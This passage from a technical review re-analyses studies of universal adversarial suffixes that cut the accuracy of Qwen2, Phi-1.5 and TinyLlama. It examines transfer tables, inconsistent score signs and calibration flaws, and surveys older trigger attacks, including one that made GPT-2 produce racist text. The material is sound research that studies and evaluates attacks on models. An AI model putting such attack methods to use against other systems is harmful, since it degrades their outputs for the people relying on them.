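On Qwen2 itself, however, the accuracy loss is larger with examples in 14 of 15 combinations. The four-token suffix lowers Qwen2's RTE accuracy by 0.055 without examples and by 0.179 with them, from a clean accuracy of 0.83 either way. Soor and colleagues nevertheless write that adding examples weakens the attack on Qwen2. If examples worked by anchoring a model to its task, they should have helped Qwen2 most, since it was the best at the tasks.

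The clearest case of protection is Phi-1.5 on MRPC, where it loses 0.453 in accuracy without examples and nothing with them. Its clean accuracy with examples is 0.69, the same as TinyLlama's and close to the share of paraphrases in the dataset, so it may have answered yes to every pair whether or not the suffix was present. If so, the examples made its default answer harder to overturn without making the model better at recognising paraphrases.

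The two tests also seem to use samples of different sizes, 128 and 252 inputs, so a small difference between the zero-shot and four-shot accuracy losses could come from sampling. The reversal on Qwen2 is probably too large and too regular to have come from that. Examples in the prompt may protect a model that the suffix was not fitted to and make the model it was fitted to more vulnerable. But Qwen2 is the only model here that the suffix was fitted to, so the reversal could instead be peculiar to Qwen2.

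### All directions

The reinforcement-learning study reports nine pairings of seen and target model. The numbers again stand for suffixes of 4, 6 and 10 tokens, without examples in the prompt:

| Seen model → target model | SST-2 | RTE | MRPC | BoolQ | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Qwen2 | −0.14, −0.09, −0.21 | −0.22, −0.21, −0.24 | −0.46, −0.50, −0.43 | −0.11, −0.14, −0.19 | −0.04, −0.06, 0.00 |
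| Qwen2 → Phi-1.5 | −0.31, −0.31, −0.34 | −0.15 (all three) | −0.46 (all three) | −0.02, −0.03, −0.12 | 0.00 (all three) |
| Qwen2 → TinyLlama | −0.13, −0.13, −0.24 | −0.07, −0.12, −0.10 | −0.13, −0.42, −0.39 | +0.07, −0.04, +0.04 | −0.03, −0.03, −0.02 |
| Phi-1.5 → Qwen2 | −0.11, −0.21, −0.11 | −0.05, −0.03, −0.05 | −0.46, −0.49, −0.45 | 0.00, −0.06, −0.06 | −0.05, −0.04, −0.03 |
| Phi-1.5 → Phi-1.5 | −0.30, −0.31, −0.31 | −0.15 (all three) | −0.46 (all three) | −0.03, −0.02, −0.03 | 0.00 (all three) |
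| Phi-1.5 → TinyLlama | −0.03 (all three) | 0.00, 0.00, −0.10 | −0.08, −0.14, −0.21 | +0.15, +0.10, +0.13 | −0.03, −0.03, −0.05 |
| TinyLlama → Qwen2 | −0.14, −0.07, −0.13 | −0.08, −0.03, −0.03 | −0.50, −0.47, −0.46 | −0.07, −0.08, −0.08 | −0.09, −0.03, −0.05 |
| TinyLlama → Phi-1.5 | −0.03, −0.31, −0.03 | −0.14, −0.03, −0.07 | −0.43, −0.42, −0.46 | −0.16, −0.16, −0.17 | −0.03 (all three) |
| TinyLlama → TinyLlama | −0.28, −0.31, −0.13 | −0.15 (all three) | −0.46 (all three) | −0.03, −0.05, −0.15 | 0.00 (all three) |

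The most informative rows are those in which a suffix from a weaker model is applied to Qwen2, because Qwen2's clean accuracy is high enough to fall substantially. On SST-2, where that accuracy is 0.89, six suffixes found on Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama lowered it by 0.07 to 0.21. Suffixes found on Qwen2 itself lowered it by 0.09 to 0.21, which is hardly more. This is the best evidence for transfer in either study, since even after the largest drop Qwen2 still gets 68% of the sentences right and can't be giving them all the same label unless one label is much more common in the sample.

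On RTE, by contrast, Qwen2 loses 0.21 to 0.24 in accuracy under its own suffixes but only 0.03 to 0.08 under suffixes found on Phi-1.5 or TinyLlama, so most of the loss depends on having searched on Qwen2. On MRPC, the suffixes from the other two models reduce Qwen2's accuracy to between 0.24 and 0.29, about what a model would score by always answering no. Across the tasks other than MRPC, suffixes from either model lower Qwen2's accuracy by an average of 0.07.

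A transferred suffix can also raise the target model's accuracy. Suffixes from Phi-1.5 raise TinyLlama's accuracy on BoolQ by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.13, and two of the three suffixes from Qwen2 raise it too. The average effect of the four-token suffix from Phi-1.5 on TinyLlama across the five tasks is almost zero, because the gain on BoolQ cancels the losses elsewhere. The reinforcement-learning study suggests that differences in capacity and in the models' prior leanings may explain its weak results on TinyLlama, but it does not discuss the gains on BoolQ.

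The suffixes may have raised TinyLlama's accuracy by pushing it towards yes, the more common answer. Its accuracy rose from 0.52 on clean inputs to between 0.62 and 0.67, and always answering yes would score about 0.62 if the test questions had the same balance of answers as the training questions. The suffixes can't have pushed it towards yes on every task, though, because its accuracy on MRPC fell under the same suffixes, and yes is the more common answer there too.

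### Two numbers that do not fit

Phi-1.5's clean accuracy on MRPC in this study is 0.70. Switching from always answering yes to always answering no would lower it to 0.30, a change of −0.40, but the table gives −0.46. The mismatch is larger on RTE, where the same switch would lower accuracy from 0.52 to 0.48, a change of −0.04, but the table gives −0.15.

A full switch would produce changes of −0.46 and −0.15 only if the clean accuracies were 0.73 and about 0.575. Soor and colleagues report 0.73 and 0.57 for Phi-1.5 on these tasks. The most likely explanation is that the reinforcement-learning study measured its changes against a different baseline from the one it reported, perhaps on a different sample of inputs. If so, applying its changes to its clean accuracies gives slightly wrong results throughout.

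In the rows for suffixes found on TinyLlama, the Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama columns appear to be swapped. In the other rows, Phi-1.5 always changes by −0.15 on RTE, −0.46 on MRPC and 0.00 on PIQA. In the TinyLlama rows, these numbers are in the TinyLlama column, and the Phi-1.5 column has the −0.03 on PIQA that is typical of TinyLlama.

The SST-2 results strengthen the suspicion. TinyLlama's clean accuracy there is 0.50, so a loss of 0.31 would leave it at 0.19. To score that far below chance on a two-way task, a model would have to distinguish the two classes quite well and then choose the wrong label. The same loss would leave Phi-1.5 at 0.39, close to the accuracy of the constant answer inferred from the other study. With six tokens, both columns also have identical changes in accuracy and confidence on SST-2, so somebody may have copied one cell over the other.

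If the columns were exchanged, TinyLlama's suffixes would still transfer. The results printed as TinyLlama's vulnerability to its own suffixes would become results for Phi-1.5, with the same constant-label pattern as before. Phi-1.5 would then have shown the same changes on MRPC and RTE under all nine suffixes in the study, whichever model they came from.

### Older methods and the missing random suffix

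Both studies reran the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues and AutoPrompt, a method that uses gradients to choose the tokens of a prompt one position at a time. Soor and colleagues also tried soft prompt tuning, which learns free vectors instead of tokens. They then replaced each vector with the nearest real token, a step that could easily destroy its effect. These are the zero-shot changes for four-token suffixes found and tested on Qwen2:

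| Search method | SST-2 | RTE | MRPC | BoolQ | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues' method, in the gradient study | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| The same method, in the reinforcement-learning study | −0.07 | −0.15 | −0.21 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| AutoPrompt, in the gradient study | +0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| AutoPrompt, in the reinforcement-learning study | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.01 | −0.04 |
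| New gradient search | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.28 | −0.16 | −0.06 |
| New reinforcement-learning search | −0.14 | −0.22 | −0.46 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

Each new method lowers accuracy more than Wallace and colleagues' older method in its own study, except on PIQA, where the older method lowers Qwen2's accuracy four times as much as reinforcement learning does. But the older method's average effect is −0.016 in the gradient-search study and −0.134 in the reinforcement-learning study, on the same model, tasks and suffix length. The larger effect is close to that of the new gradient search (−0.146). The result of a search evidently depends a good deal on settings or luck that neither study reports, so comparing one suffix per method cannot show whether a method is better or just had a better run.

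Soor and colleagues attribute the weakness of the older methods to tokens that follow local gradients too closely, AutoPrompt's conservative changes at one position at a time, and the loss from converting learned vectors into tokens. They did not test these explanations separately.

The new suffixes' advantage is also smaller on the target models than on Qwen2. Across 20 combinations of target model, task and prompt, the new suffix causes the largest loss of accuracy in nine, ties for the largest in three, and does worse than at least one older method in eight. The eight include every combination that uses BoolQ. On that task, AutoPrompt's suffix lowers TinyLlama's accuracy by 0.20 without examples and 0.27 with them, while the new suffix lowers it by 0.14 and 0.07. So the older searches could produce suffixes that transfer, even though Soor and colleagues describe them in their conclusion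 as "too brittle or too weak".

Neither study tests random suffixes of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy loss comes from the search and how much from putting any gibberish between the question and the answer prefix. *FlipJev* includes a neutral note as a control, which flipped none of the unseen documents.

The suffixes from the older methods serve as a makeshift control. Like the new suffix, they are four tokens long and mostly gibberish, but without examples in the prompt they lower Phi-1.5's accuracy by only 0.01 on MRPC and not at all on RTE. The new suffix lowers it by 0.453 and 0.141. So not every odd string makes Phi-1.5 switch labels, and the new search probably did find something on Qwen2 that transfers. Three strings are a very small control, though, and the results with examples in the prompt are less reassuring. There, all three strings lower MRPC accuracy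 by 0.04 on both Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama. Six identical results from unrelated strings suggest either that the choice of string hardly mattered or that the clean and attacked runs used slightly different samples.

### Later versions

Some of these irregularities may have been corrected since. The 10-page preprint by Soor and colleagues dates from 9 December 2025, but *FlipJev* cites a 16-page version from the proceedings of ICPR 2026, a pattern recognition conference. The longer version could include corrected tables or further tests. *FlipJev* mentions the work only as an earlier example of suffixes that lower accuracy on several tasks, and did not rerun it. Neither study appears to have been independently replicated by October 2026.

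## What the calibrated score measures and when it disagrees with accuracy

A confidence score is most useful when accuracy doesn't change, because it can distinguish a suffix that did nothing from one that brought many answers close to flipping. Both December studies report such a score with every accuracy change. In *Universal Adversarial Suffixes for Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Calibrated Reward*, three suffixes from Qwen2 leave Phi-1.5's accuracy on PIQA unchanged, but CalCE rises by 0.11, 0.67 and 0.46. These increases mean that the correct answer kept a geometric average of 90%, 51% and 63% of its probability.

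Both studies rely on this advantage where their accuracy results are weak. Qwen2's suffixes reduce TinyLlama's zero-shot accuracy on PIQA by only 0.03 to 0.08 but change its calibrated score by 1.3 to 1.7. Soor and colleagues take this to mean that the suffix attacks the model's confidence "even without many prediction flips". The reinforcement-learning study similarly describes its BoolQ results as "boundary tilting without frequent label flips" and adds that a calibrated reward encourages this.

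However, many answers can flip with little net change in accuracy, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right offset each other. In *DecisionPivot*, a benchmark for typed decision models, Zhuang, Lei and colleagues (2026) reordered the answer options for a model called Kev 27B. Its accuracy fell by only 0.5 points, but 4.9% of its answers changed, including 2.0% that went from right to wrong and 1.5% that went from wrong to right. BoolQ accuracy isn't always stable in the reinforcement-learning study either. Qwen2's accuracy there falls by 0.11 to 0.19 under its own suffixes.

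The larger problem is that the score covers only the correct label, so it can't show whether the model has moved closer to the wrong one.

### The null prompt drops out of the reported change

Write *p(y | x)* for the summed probability of the correct label's surfaces, so that CalLogP is its logarithm minus the same logarithm under the null prompt. Soor and colleagues average CalLogP over the test set with the suffix and without it, and report the difference. For one example with suffix δ, the difference is

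$$\big[\log p(y\mid x,\delta)-\log p(y\mid\text{null})\big]-\big[\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid\text{null})\big]=\log\frac{p(y\mid x,\delta)}{p(y\mid x)}$$

The null prompt contains no suffix, so its term is the same in both brackets and cancels. Calibration therefore has no effect on the reported change in confidence, which equals the change in the raw log-probability of the correct label. If a suffix makes a model lean towards "no" whatever the question, the reported change includes all of that lean, even though Soor and colleagues describe the score as the support left for the correct label "after removing prior bias".

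For CalCE, the cancellation is complete only when a label has one surface, for the same reason that the null term then has no effect on the gradient. With several surfaces, the null probabilities act as weights, and CalCE and CalLogP can disagree about whether a suffix did harm. In the invented movie review, "positive" has a probability of 0.30 and "Positive" has 0.10, with null probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01. If a suffix changes the first two probabilities to 0.36 and 0.05, the label's total rises from 0.40 to 0.41, so CalLogP rises by 0.02, a slight gain in support. But the sum of the ratios in CalCE falls from 17.5 to 14, so CalCE rises by 0.22, which counts as damage.

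### What calibration does to the clean scores

The null term does affect the scores before an attack. Each cell gives the clean CalLogP that Soor and colleagues report for Qwen2, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama, in that order:

| Prompt | SST-2 | RTE | MRPC | BoolQ | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 8.58 / 4.51 / 5.11 | 5.19 / 4.50 / 3.24 | 6.09 / 4.21 / 2.68 | 3.70 / 3.50 / 3.05 | 3.35 / 2.62 / 0.45 |
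| Four-shot | 0.98 / 0.59 / 0.08 | 0.66 / −0.04 / 0.02 | 0.02 / 0.10 / −0.14 | 0.61 / 0.69 / 0.05 | −0.12 / −0.05 / −0.05 |

The zero-shot scores are too high to measure evidence for the answer. CalLogP has the same form as pointwise V-information, which compares how well a model predicts a label with the input and with an uninformative null input (*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) sets out the definitions). *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the original version, in which the null model is trained on the labels alone, so its predictions reflect which answers are possible and how common they are. With two equally common labels, an input can then add at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats on average (a nat is the natural-logarithm unit of information). Qwen2 scores 8.58 on SST-2, about twelve times that limit.

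Most of the 8.58 probably comes from the instructions. After a bare "The answer is:", a model is unlikely to write "positive" or "negative". If each word has a probability of 0.0001, and a prompt that names the two options raises each to 0.5, CalLogP is ln 5,000 ≈ 8.5 even if the review has no effect on the model's answer. This also explains how TinyLlama can score higher than Phi-1.5 on SST-2 (5.11 against 4.51) despite its lower accuracy (0.45 against 0.71).

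With four solved examples in the prompt, the scores fall close to zero. Soor and colleagues call this a dramatic improvement in calibration, though by their own definition a lower score means less support for the correct label. If the null prompt were still the bare prefix, the drop on SST-2 would mean that the examples made the correct label about 2,000 times less probable, which would be bizarre because each example ends in a label word. The four-shot null prompt almost certainly included the examples, contrary to the printed definition. In that case, scores near zero mean that, on average, the input added little support for the correct label beyond what the examples already gave.

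The score can also be negative, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* interprets as meaning that the model would do better by ignoring the input. Qwen2 scores −0.12 on PIQA with an accuracy of 0.65, so a minority of badly wrong predictions may be lowering its average.

Calibration also matters when comparing two labels, because the null prompt can favour either one. On BoolQ, Holtzman and colleagues scored the answers from the null prompt alone, and accuracy was 62.2% with two sizes of GPT-3 and 37.8% with the other two. These figures sum to 100%, so the null prompt evidently favoured "yes" in two of the models and "no" in the others. Subtracting the null term therefore helps "no" in some models and "yes" in others, even within one family.

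### A correct label can gain support and still lose

Suppose the correct answer to a BoolQ question is yes, and a suffix changes the probabilities as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Without suffix | With suffix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "yes" | 0.02 | 0.03 | × 1.5 |
| Probability of "no" | 0.01 | 0.06 | × 6 |
| Log-probability of "yes" | −3.91 | −3.51 | +0.41 |
| Margin (log "yes" minus log "no") | +0.69 | −0.69 | −1.39 |
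| Answer | yes | no | flipped |

CalLogP rises by 0.41 nats, whatever the null prompt. By that score the suffix helped the model, but the answer is now wrong.

To see why, split the probability of the correct label into two factors: the total probability *M* on all the labels, and the correct label's share *q* of that total:

$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)},\qquad \log p(y\mid x)=\log q(y\mid x)+\log M(x)$$

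Only *q* affects the answer. In the example, *q* falls from 0.67 to 0.33, which lowers its logarithm by 0.69, but *M* rises from 0.03 to 0.09, which raises its logarithm by 1.10. The sum of the two logarithms therefore rises by 0.41. A suffix can raise CalLogP just by making the model more likely to write a label word, even though this doesn't change the answer.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) used the same cause to explain why benchmark results are harder to predict than training loss as models grow. For five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, they measured how closely the score on each question followed the computing power used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score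 was the log-probability of the correct answer. When that answer's probability was divided by the total probability of all the answer choices, only about 40% did. Converting the result to accuracy weakened the relationship further.

Whether the model answers correctly also depends on how probability is spread over the wrong choices. If the correct answer to a four-way question has a probability of 0.4, the model is right when the three wrong choices have 0.2 each and wrong when one of them has the full 0.6. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong choices tend to rise together as models grow, but only loosely. For the same probability of the right choice, the probabilities of the wrong ones could differ by several orders of magnitude. These differences do not average out over a benchmark. Schaeffer and colleagues compared models rather than prompts with and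 without a suffix, but *q* and *M* combine in the same way in both cases.

Some evidence favours using the correct label's probability on its own. Lu and colleagues computed a score much like CalLogP, with a null prompt that kept the labels of the solved examples and blanked out their texts. For the largest GPT-3 model on RTE, accuracy was 4% on the lowest-scoring fifth of examples and 93% on the highest-scoring fifth. But they compared different examples under one prompt format, where *M* probably varied little. A suffix test compares two prompts. Their scores were also much noisier for the smallest model. For models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, the scores mostly correlated negatively with how well human annotators agreed. All three models in the December studies are well below that size.

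In its DataDecide project, the research institute Ai2 used small models to predict which training data would work best for larger ones. On five tasks, raw answer probabilities were more useful at small scale than scores that penalise probability on wrong answers. Raw probability can therefore provide useful information that accuracy misses, so a tester has reason to report it alongside a score that accounts for competing answers.

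### Which sign means damage in the gradient study

Soor and colleagues report these changes under the heading of CalLogP, for suffixes of 4, 6 and 10 tokens found on Qwen2:

| Target model and prompt | SST-2 | RTE | MRPC | BoolQ | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, zero-shot | +0.428, +0.089, +0.108 | −0.069, +0.285, +0.265 | +0.018, +0.065, +0.207 | +0.618, +0.753, +0.748 | +0.275, +0.369, +0.142 |
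| Qwen2, four-shot | −0.478, −1.325, −0.382 | −0.420, +0.004, +0.261 | −0.351, −0.397, +0.118 | +0.076, −0.213, +0.298 | −0.228, −0.080, −0.242 |
| Phi-1.5, zero-shot | +0.142, −0.094, −0.132 | +0.110, +0.079, +0.096 | +0.201, +0.248, +0.182 | −0.024, −0.224, −0.199 | −0.229, −0.281, −0.450 |
| Phi-1.5, four-shot | −0.243, −0.421, −1.166 | +0.200, +0.178, +0.016 | −0.103, −0.098, −0.704 | −0.426, −0.839, −0.855 | −1.224, −1.263, −1.976 |
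| TinyLlama, zero-shot | +0.448, +0.780, +0.395 | +0.284, +0.344, +0.530 | +0.178, +0.242, +0.303 | −0.158, −0.146, −0.191 | +1.335, +1.487, +1.658 |
| TinyLlama, four-shot | −0.921, −0.978, −1.484 | −0.217, −0.139, −0.066 | −0.223, −0.138, −0.254 | −1.463, −0.978, −1.484 | −0.072, −0.114, −0.140 |

Soor and colleagues contradict themselves about how to read these numbers. In their metrics section, they define the change as the attacked score minus the clean one and treat a large negative value as a sign of a stronger attack. In their results section, they treat a positive value as the sign of a stronger attack. When they compare their method with older ones, they call the same column CalCE, for which a positive value would mean damage. In their conclusion, they say the suffixes reduce calibrated log-probabilities, which matches the first reading.

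It is hard to tell at a glance from the signs of the changes whether the column holds CalLogP, as its heading says, or CalCE, because 33 of the 45 zero-shot changes are positive and 37 of the 45 four-shot changes are negative. Accuracy falls in 86 of the 90 cells. If the column holds CalLogP, the correct label gained probability in 40 of those 86 cells, 32 of them zero-shot. If it holds CalCE, the correct label gained probability in 46, 34 of them four-shot. Either way, the score and accuracy disagree in most cells of one setting.

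The meaning of the four-shot results also depends on the sign. Soor and colleagues treat the negative values as evidence that solved examples protect a model. But under the definition in their metrics section, those values would mean that the suffixes damaged confidence more when the prompt contained examples.

The zero-shot changes look more like changes in CalCE. The search is designed to raise CalCE on Qwen2, and 14 of Qwen2's 15 zero-shot changes are positive. In the reinforcement-learning study, where the sign is clearer, the CalCE changes are positive in all 15 Qwen2 cells. The signs in the two studies agree less often on the target models, matching in 12 of 15 cells on TinyLlama and only 4 of 15 on Phi-1.5. The two searches found different suffixes, so their results need not match.

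The positive values could also mean that the search optimised in the wrong direction. Soor and colleagues print a training loss that, if minimised, would make the correct label more probable. A search that did this would produce positive CalLogP changes on Qwen2, and accuracy could still fall if the wrong label gained even more, as in the invented BoolQ question. So the drop in accuracy does not prove that the code optimised in the intended direction.

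The four-shot numbers look more like CalLogP, because reading them as CalCE would imply a strangely low probability for the correct answer before the attack. For Phi-1.5 on PIQA with the ten-token suffix, the change is −1.976. Read as CalCE, and ignoring the weights on surfaces, this would mean that the suffix made the correct answer about seven times as probable. The attacked model was right on only 47% of inputs, and on the rest the correct answer can have had a probability of at most 0.5. Since no probability can exceed one, the correct answer's average probability without the suffix would have to be below 0.10. This limit is approximate, because overlapping surfaces such as "yes" and "yes." count some probability twice. Such a low value would be strange after four solved examples that show the model which answers to give. The same calculation for Qwen2 on SST-2 with six tokens gives a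 limit of about 0.19, for a model that was right 76% of the time.

The column may mix the two scores, with CalCE in the zero-shot half and CalLogP in the four-shot half. If so, the correct label would have lost support in 66 of the 86 cells where accuracy fell, and most of the disagreement would disappear. Nothing in the study states this, and only its code or raw probabilities could confirm it. The column has at least one other error. For the four-token suffix on Phi-1.5 and PIQA, the zero-shot change is −0.229 here, but the comparison with older methods lists it as −1.23, the four-shot value.

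### Disagreement where the sign is clear

The wording of the reinforcement-learning study is also inconsistent. It states that a lower CalCE means weaker confidence in the correct label, but CalCE is a loss, so a lower value means more support for that label. It also states that stronger attacks produce more positive changes, which agrees with its formula. Its clean scores, such as −8.60 for Qwen2 on SST-2, confirm that lower values mean more support, because they match the CalLogP values of Soor and colleagues with the sign reversed, to within 0.09.

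These are its changes in CalCE, again for 4, 6 and 10 tokens and without solved examples. A positive value means that the correct label lost support:

| Seen model → target model | SST-2 | RTE | MRPC | BoolQ | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Qwen2 | +0.55, +0.60, +1.72 | +0.26, +0.26, +0.40 | +0.47, +0.48, +0.43 | +0.43, +0.43, +0.86 | +0.45, +0.33, +0.81 |
| Qwen2 → Phi-1.5 | +0.12, +0.16, +0.43 | +0.10, +0.12, +0.13 | −0.22, −0.03, −0.28 | +0.09, +0.23, +0.21 | +0.11, +0.67, +0.46 |
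| Qwen2 → TinyLlama | +0.22, +0.15, +0.38 | +0.23, +0.33, +0.21 | +0.19, +0.26, +0.16 | +0.95, +0.71, +1.39 | +1.36, +1.14, +1.48 |
| Phi-1.5 → Qwen2 | +2.08, +1.04, −0.25 | +0.19, +0.28, +0.30 | +0.09, −0.10, −0.23 | +1.94, +0.55, −0.79 | +2.05, +0.80, −0.16 |
| Phi-1.5 → Phi-1.5 | +0.36, +0.77, +0.10 | +0.15, +0.12, +0.13 | +0.06, +0.02, +0.07 | −0.02, +0.50, +0.23 | +0.40, +0.34, +0.36 |
| Phi-1.5 → TinyLlama | −0.55, −0.58, −0.12 | +0.06, +0.34, +0.19 | −0.03, −0.02, −0.12 | +1.87, +1.62, +1.84 | −0.16, −0.16, −0.15 |
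| TinyLlama → Qwen2 | +0.22, +0.47, +0.46 | −0.17, −0.23, −0.28 | +0.23, +0.28, +0.29 | −1.05, −0.52, −0.31 | −0.38, +0.75, +0.64 |
| TinyLlama → Phi-1.5 | −0.52, +0.54, −0.74 | −0.55, −0.31, −0.42 | −0.45, −0.23, −0.32 | −0.54, +1.50, +1.00 | −1.61, −1.26, −1.37 |
| TinyLlama → TinyLlama | +0.23, +0.54, +0.63 | +0.22, +0.25, +0.25 | +0.13, +0.11, +0.11 | +0.19, +0.55, +0.75 | +0.17, +0.19, +0.23 |

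On the model used for the search, CalCE rises in 44 of 45 cells, so the search succeeded. On the other models, it rises in only 54 of 90 cells. In each of the other 36, accuracy falls even though the correct label becomes more probable. For example, on MRPC, the ten-token suffix from Qwen2 makes the correct label about a third more probable on Phi-1.5, but accuracy drops by 0.46.

The calibrated score can also indicate a strong attack when accuracy rises. On BoolQ, the four-token suffix from Phi-1.5 cuts the probability TinyLlama gives the correct label to about 15% of its original value, but accuracy rises by 0.15. A tester who looked only at the score would count this as one of the strongest transferred attacks in the table.

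The calibrated score and accuracy also disagree in a comparison of search methods. On Qwen2 and SST-2, the study's rerun of AutoPrompt raises CalCE by 1.40 and the trigger search of Wallace and colleagues raises it by 1.10, while the new method, which was built to maximise CalCE, raises it by 0.55. But the new method's suffix lowers accuracy the most.

The accuracy changes suggest that the Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama columns are swapped for suffixes found on TinyLlama, but these scores also make that less likely. If the columns were swapped, the search would have lowered its objective on TinyLlama, its seen model, in 12 of 15 cells, though it almost never failed on the other two models.

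### Scores that include the rival label

The simplest remedy is to report *M*, the total probability on all labels, separately from *q*, the correct label's share of that total. In a task with two labels, the answer is right whenever *q* is above 0.5. A suffix that lowers *q* from 0.9 to 0.6 brings the model closer to an error, while one that only lowers *M* makes it less likely to answer in the expected form. The December scores can't distinguish these effects.

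The margin contains the same information as *q* when there are two labels, and it can take the null prompt into account. For the correct label *y* and its strongest rival *r*, the calibrated margin is

$$m_{\text{cal}}(x)=\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(y\mid\text{null})}{p(r\mid\text{null})}$$

Suppose the null prompt in the invented BoolQ question gives "yes" 0.01 and "no" 0.04. The calibrated margin is then +2.08 without the suffix and +0.69 with it. A tester who chose answers by calibrated scores, as Zhao and colleagues did, would still get "yes" after the attack, while a tester who used raw scores would get "no". The margin changes by −1.39 either way, because the null prompt doesn't include the suffix, so its scores affect both calibrated margins equally and again cancel.

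The tester has to put the suffix in the null prompt to stop the cancellation. This is closer to the method of Zhao and colleagues, who blanked out only the input. It also resembles conditional V-information, which *Data Checklist* (2024) describes as what an input reveals about the label beyond some known feature, such as the input's length. Here the known feature is the suffix.

Write *m(x)* for the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no", and *b* for the same difference with a blank input. Add a subscript δ when the suffix is present. Then

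$$m_\delta(x)-m(x)=\underbrace{(b_\delta-b)}_{\text{shifted lean}}+\underbrace{\big[(m_\delta(x)-b_\delta)-(m(x)-b)\big]}_{\text{changed use of the input}}$$

Two invented suffixes show why the split matters. Each cell is the lean towards "yes", so a negative value means that the model answers "no":

| Prompt | Blank input | Question whose answer is yes | Question whose answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
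| No suffix | 0 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Suffix A | −2 | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Suffix B | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Both suffixes make the model answer "no" to everything, and both cut accuracy from 100% to 50%. Under suffix A, the scores for the two questions still differ by three nats, and adding 2 to every score would restore both correct answers. Under suffix B, the questions no longer affect the output, so adding a constant would not help. Either effect could explain the constant-label pattern on Phi-1.5.

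The method needs a good blank, which is hard to find for the text pairs in RTE and MRPC. *Batch Calibration* reports that replacing "N/A" with random words did not solve the problem on QNLI, which also uses text pairs.

Comparing pairs of real inputs removes the need for a blank one. Zhuang and colleagues built 2,400 pairs of cases in which the correct answer is "yes" for one case and "no" for the other. In one pair, the shipping fee puts the total price one cent below a limit in one case and one cent above it in the other. They counted how often a model gave the "yes" case the higher probability of "yes", and how often it answered both cases correctly. Clef 27B, a decision model from Cloudflare, ordered 78.6% of pairs correctly but answered both cases correctly in only 25.0%. For Perplexity Decider, the figures were 92.3% and 74.1%.

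These tests involved no attack, but a tester could run the same pairs with a suffix. Suffix A would preserve the order within each pair, but suffix B would not. Even when the order is correct, a single correction may not repair the answers. When Zhuang and colleagues chose the best single threshold for Clef 27B using the test pairs themselves, the share of pairs the model answered correctly rose only from 25.0% to 30.6%.

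## Transfer in other classifiers, chat models and reasoning models

Qwen2, Phi-1.5 and TinyLlama are all small, and the weaker two often seem to have given every input the same label before any attack. Tests on other models can show whether triggers also transfer to targets that are good at their task. Some triggers do, but the studies count success in different ways. Success can mean lost accuracy, or it can mean that the trigger flipped answers that were right, forced one chosen answer, or made a chat model stop refusing.

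The added text also varies. It can be a meaningless string, a readable sentence irrelevant to the question, or an argument for a wrong answer. A misleading argument may work on several models simply because it is persuasive, so transfer is more surprising when the text is meaningless.

### Classifiers trained for the same task

Wallace and colleagues tested transfer on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They searched for one-word triggers on two classifiers at once, ESIM and DA, and tested them on a third, DA-ELMo. Each class had its own search. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without a trigger and then averaged over the five best words:

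| Correct label | ESIM (seen) | DA (seen) | DA-ELMo (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 89.5 → 0.8 | 89.5 → 0.5 | 90.9 → 0.6 |
| Neutral | 84.6 → 3.8 | 79.7 → 16.1 | 83.0 → 19.0 |
| Contradiction | 86.3 → 78.3 | 84.8 → 66.6 | 85.2 → 65.8 |

The target, DA-ELMo, loses about as much accuracy as the seen models. Wallace and colleagues write that it loses the most, but this is true only for entailment and contradiction pairs. On neutral pairs it loses 64 points, while ESIM loses 81.

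These losses are so large partly because each test covers a single class. The best word against entailment made DA label 99.4% of those pairs as contradictions, so the trigger works by pushing the model towards one label, which would do no harm on pairs that are contradictions. The same word leaves DA-ELMo with an accuracy of 0.5% on entailment pairs and 13.6% on neutral pairs. Even if it made the model label every contradiction correctly, accuracy over equal numbers of the three classes would be 38%, down from 86%.

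This is much better evidence of transfer than the switch from yes to no on Phi-1.5, because DA-ELMo was good at the task before the attack. But DA-ELMo closely resembles the seen models. It has the same design as DA with different word embeddings, and all three classifiers were trained on the same dataset.

For reading comprehension, Wallace and colleagues counted how often a trigger made a model give one chosen answer, word for word. They searched for triggers on a model called BiDAF and tested them on three others: QANet, a version of BiDAF with ELMo embeddings, and a version that reads characters. The trigger for "who" questions succeeded on 48.3% of them on BiDAF, 21.9% on QANet, 4.2% on the ELMo version and 15.4% on the character version. The trigger for "why" questions succeeded more often on the ELMo version (49.7%) than on BiDAF (31.6%). These rates probably understate the damage,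 since an attack that produces a different wrong answer counts as a failure.

Their abstract reports that a trigger produced the chosen answer to 72% of "why" questions. That figure appears to come from the ELMo version, after they queried it to decide which tokens to remove from the trigger. An attacker who could not query the target would have been limited to the 49.7%.

They also found a trigger that made the smallest GPT-2 model write racist text. With the trigger, 63% of 100 samples from that model were explicitly racist, compared with 58% from a GPT-2 model three times the size. This task has no correct answers, so the figures don't measure a loss of accuracy, and both models belong to the same family.

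Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, looked for triggers that read like ordinary phrases. Human raters judged 44% of their attack texts to be natural, against 23% for the method of Wallace and colleagues and 83% for real text. The targets were two sentiment classifiers with very different designs. One was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, and the other was built on BERT, a pretrained model from Google. These are the accuracy losses on SST-2 reviews, in percentage points:

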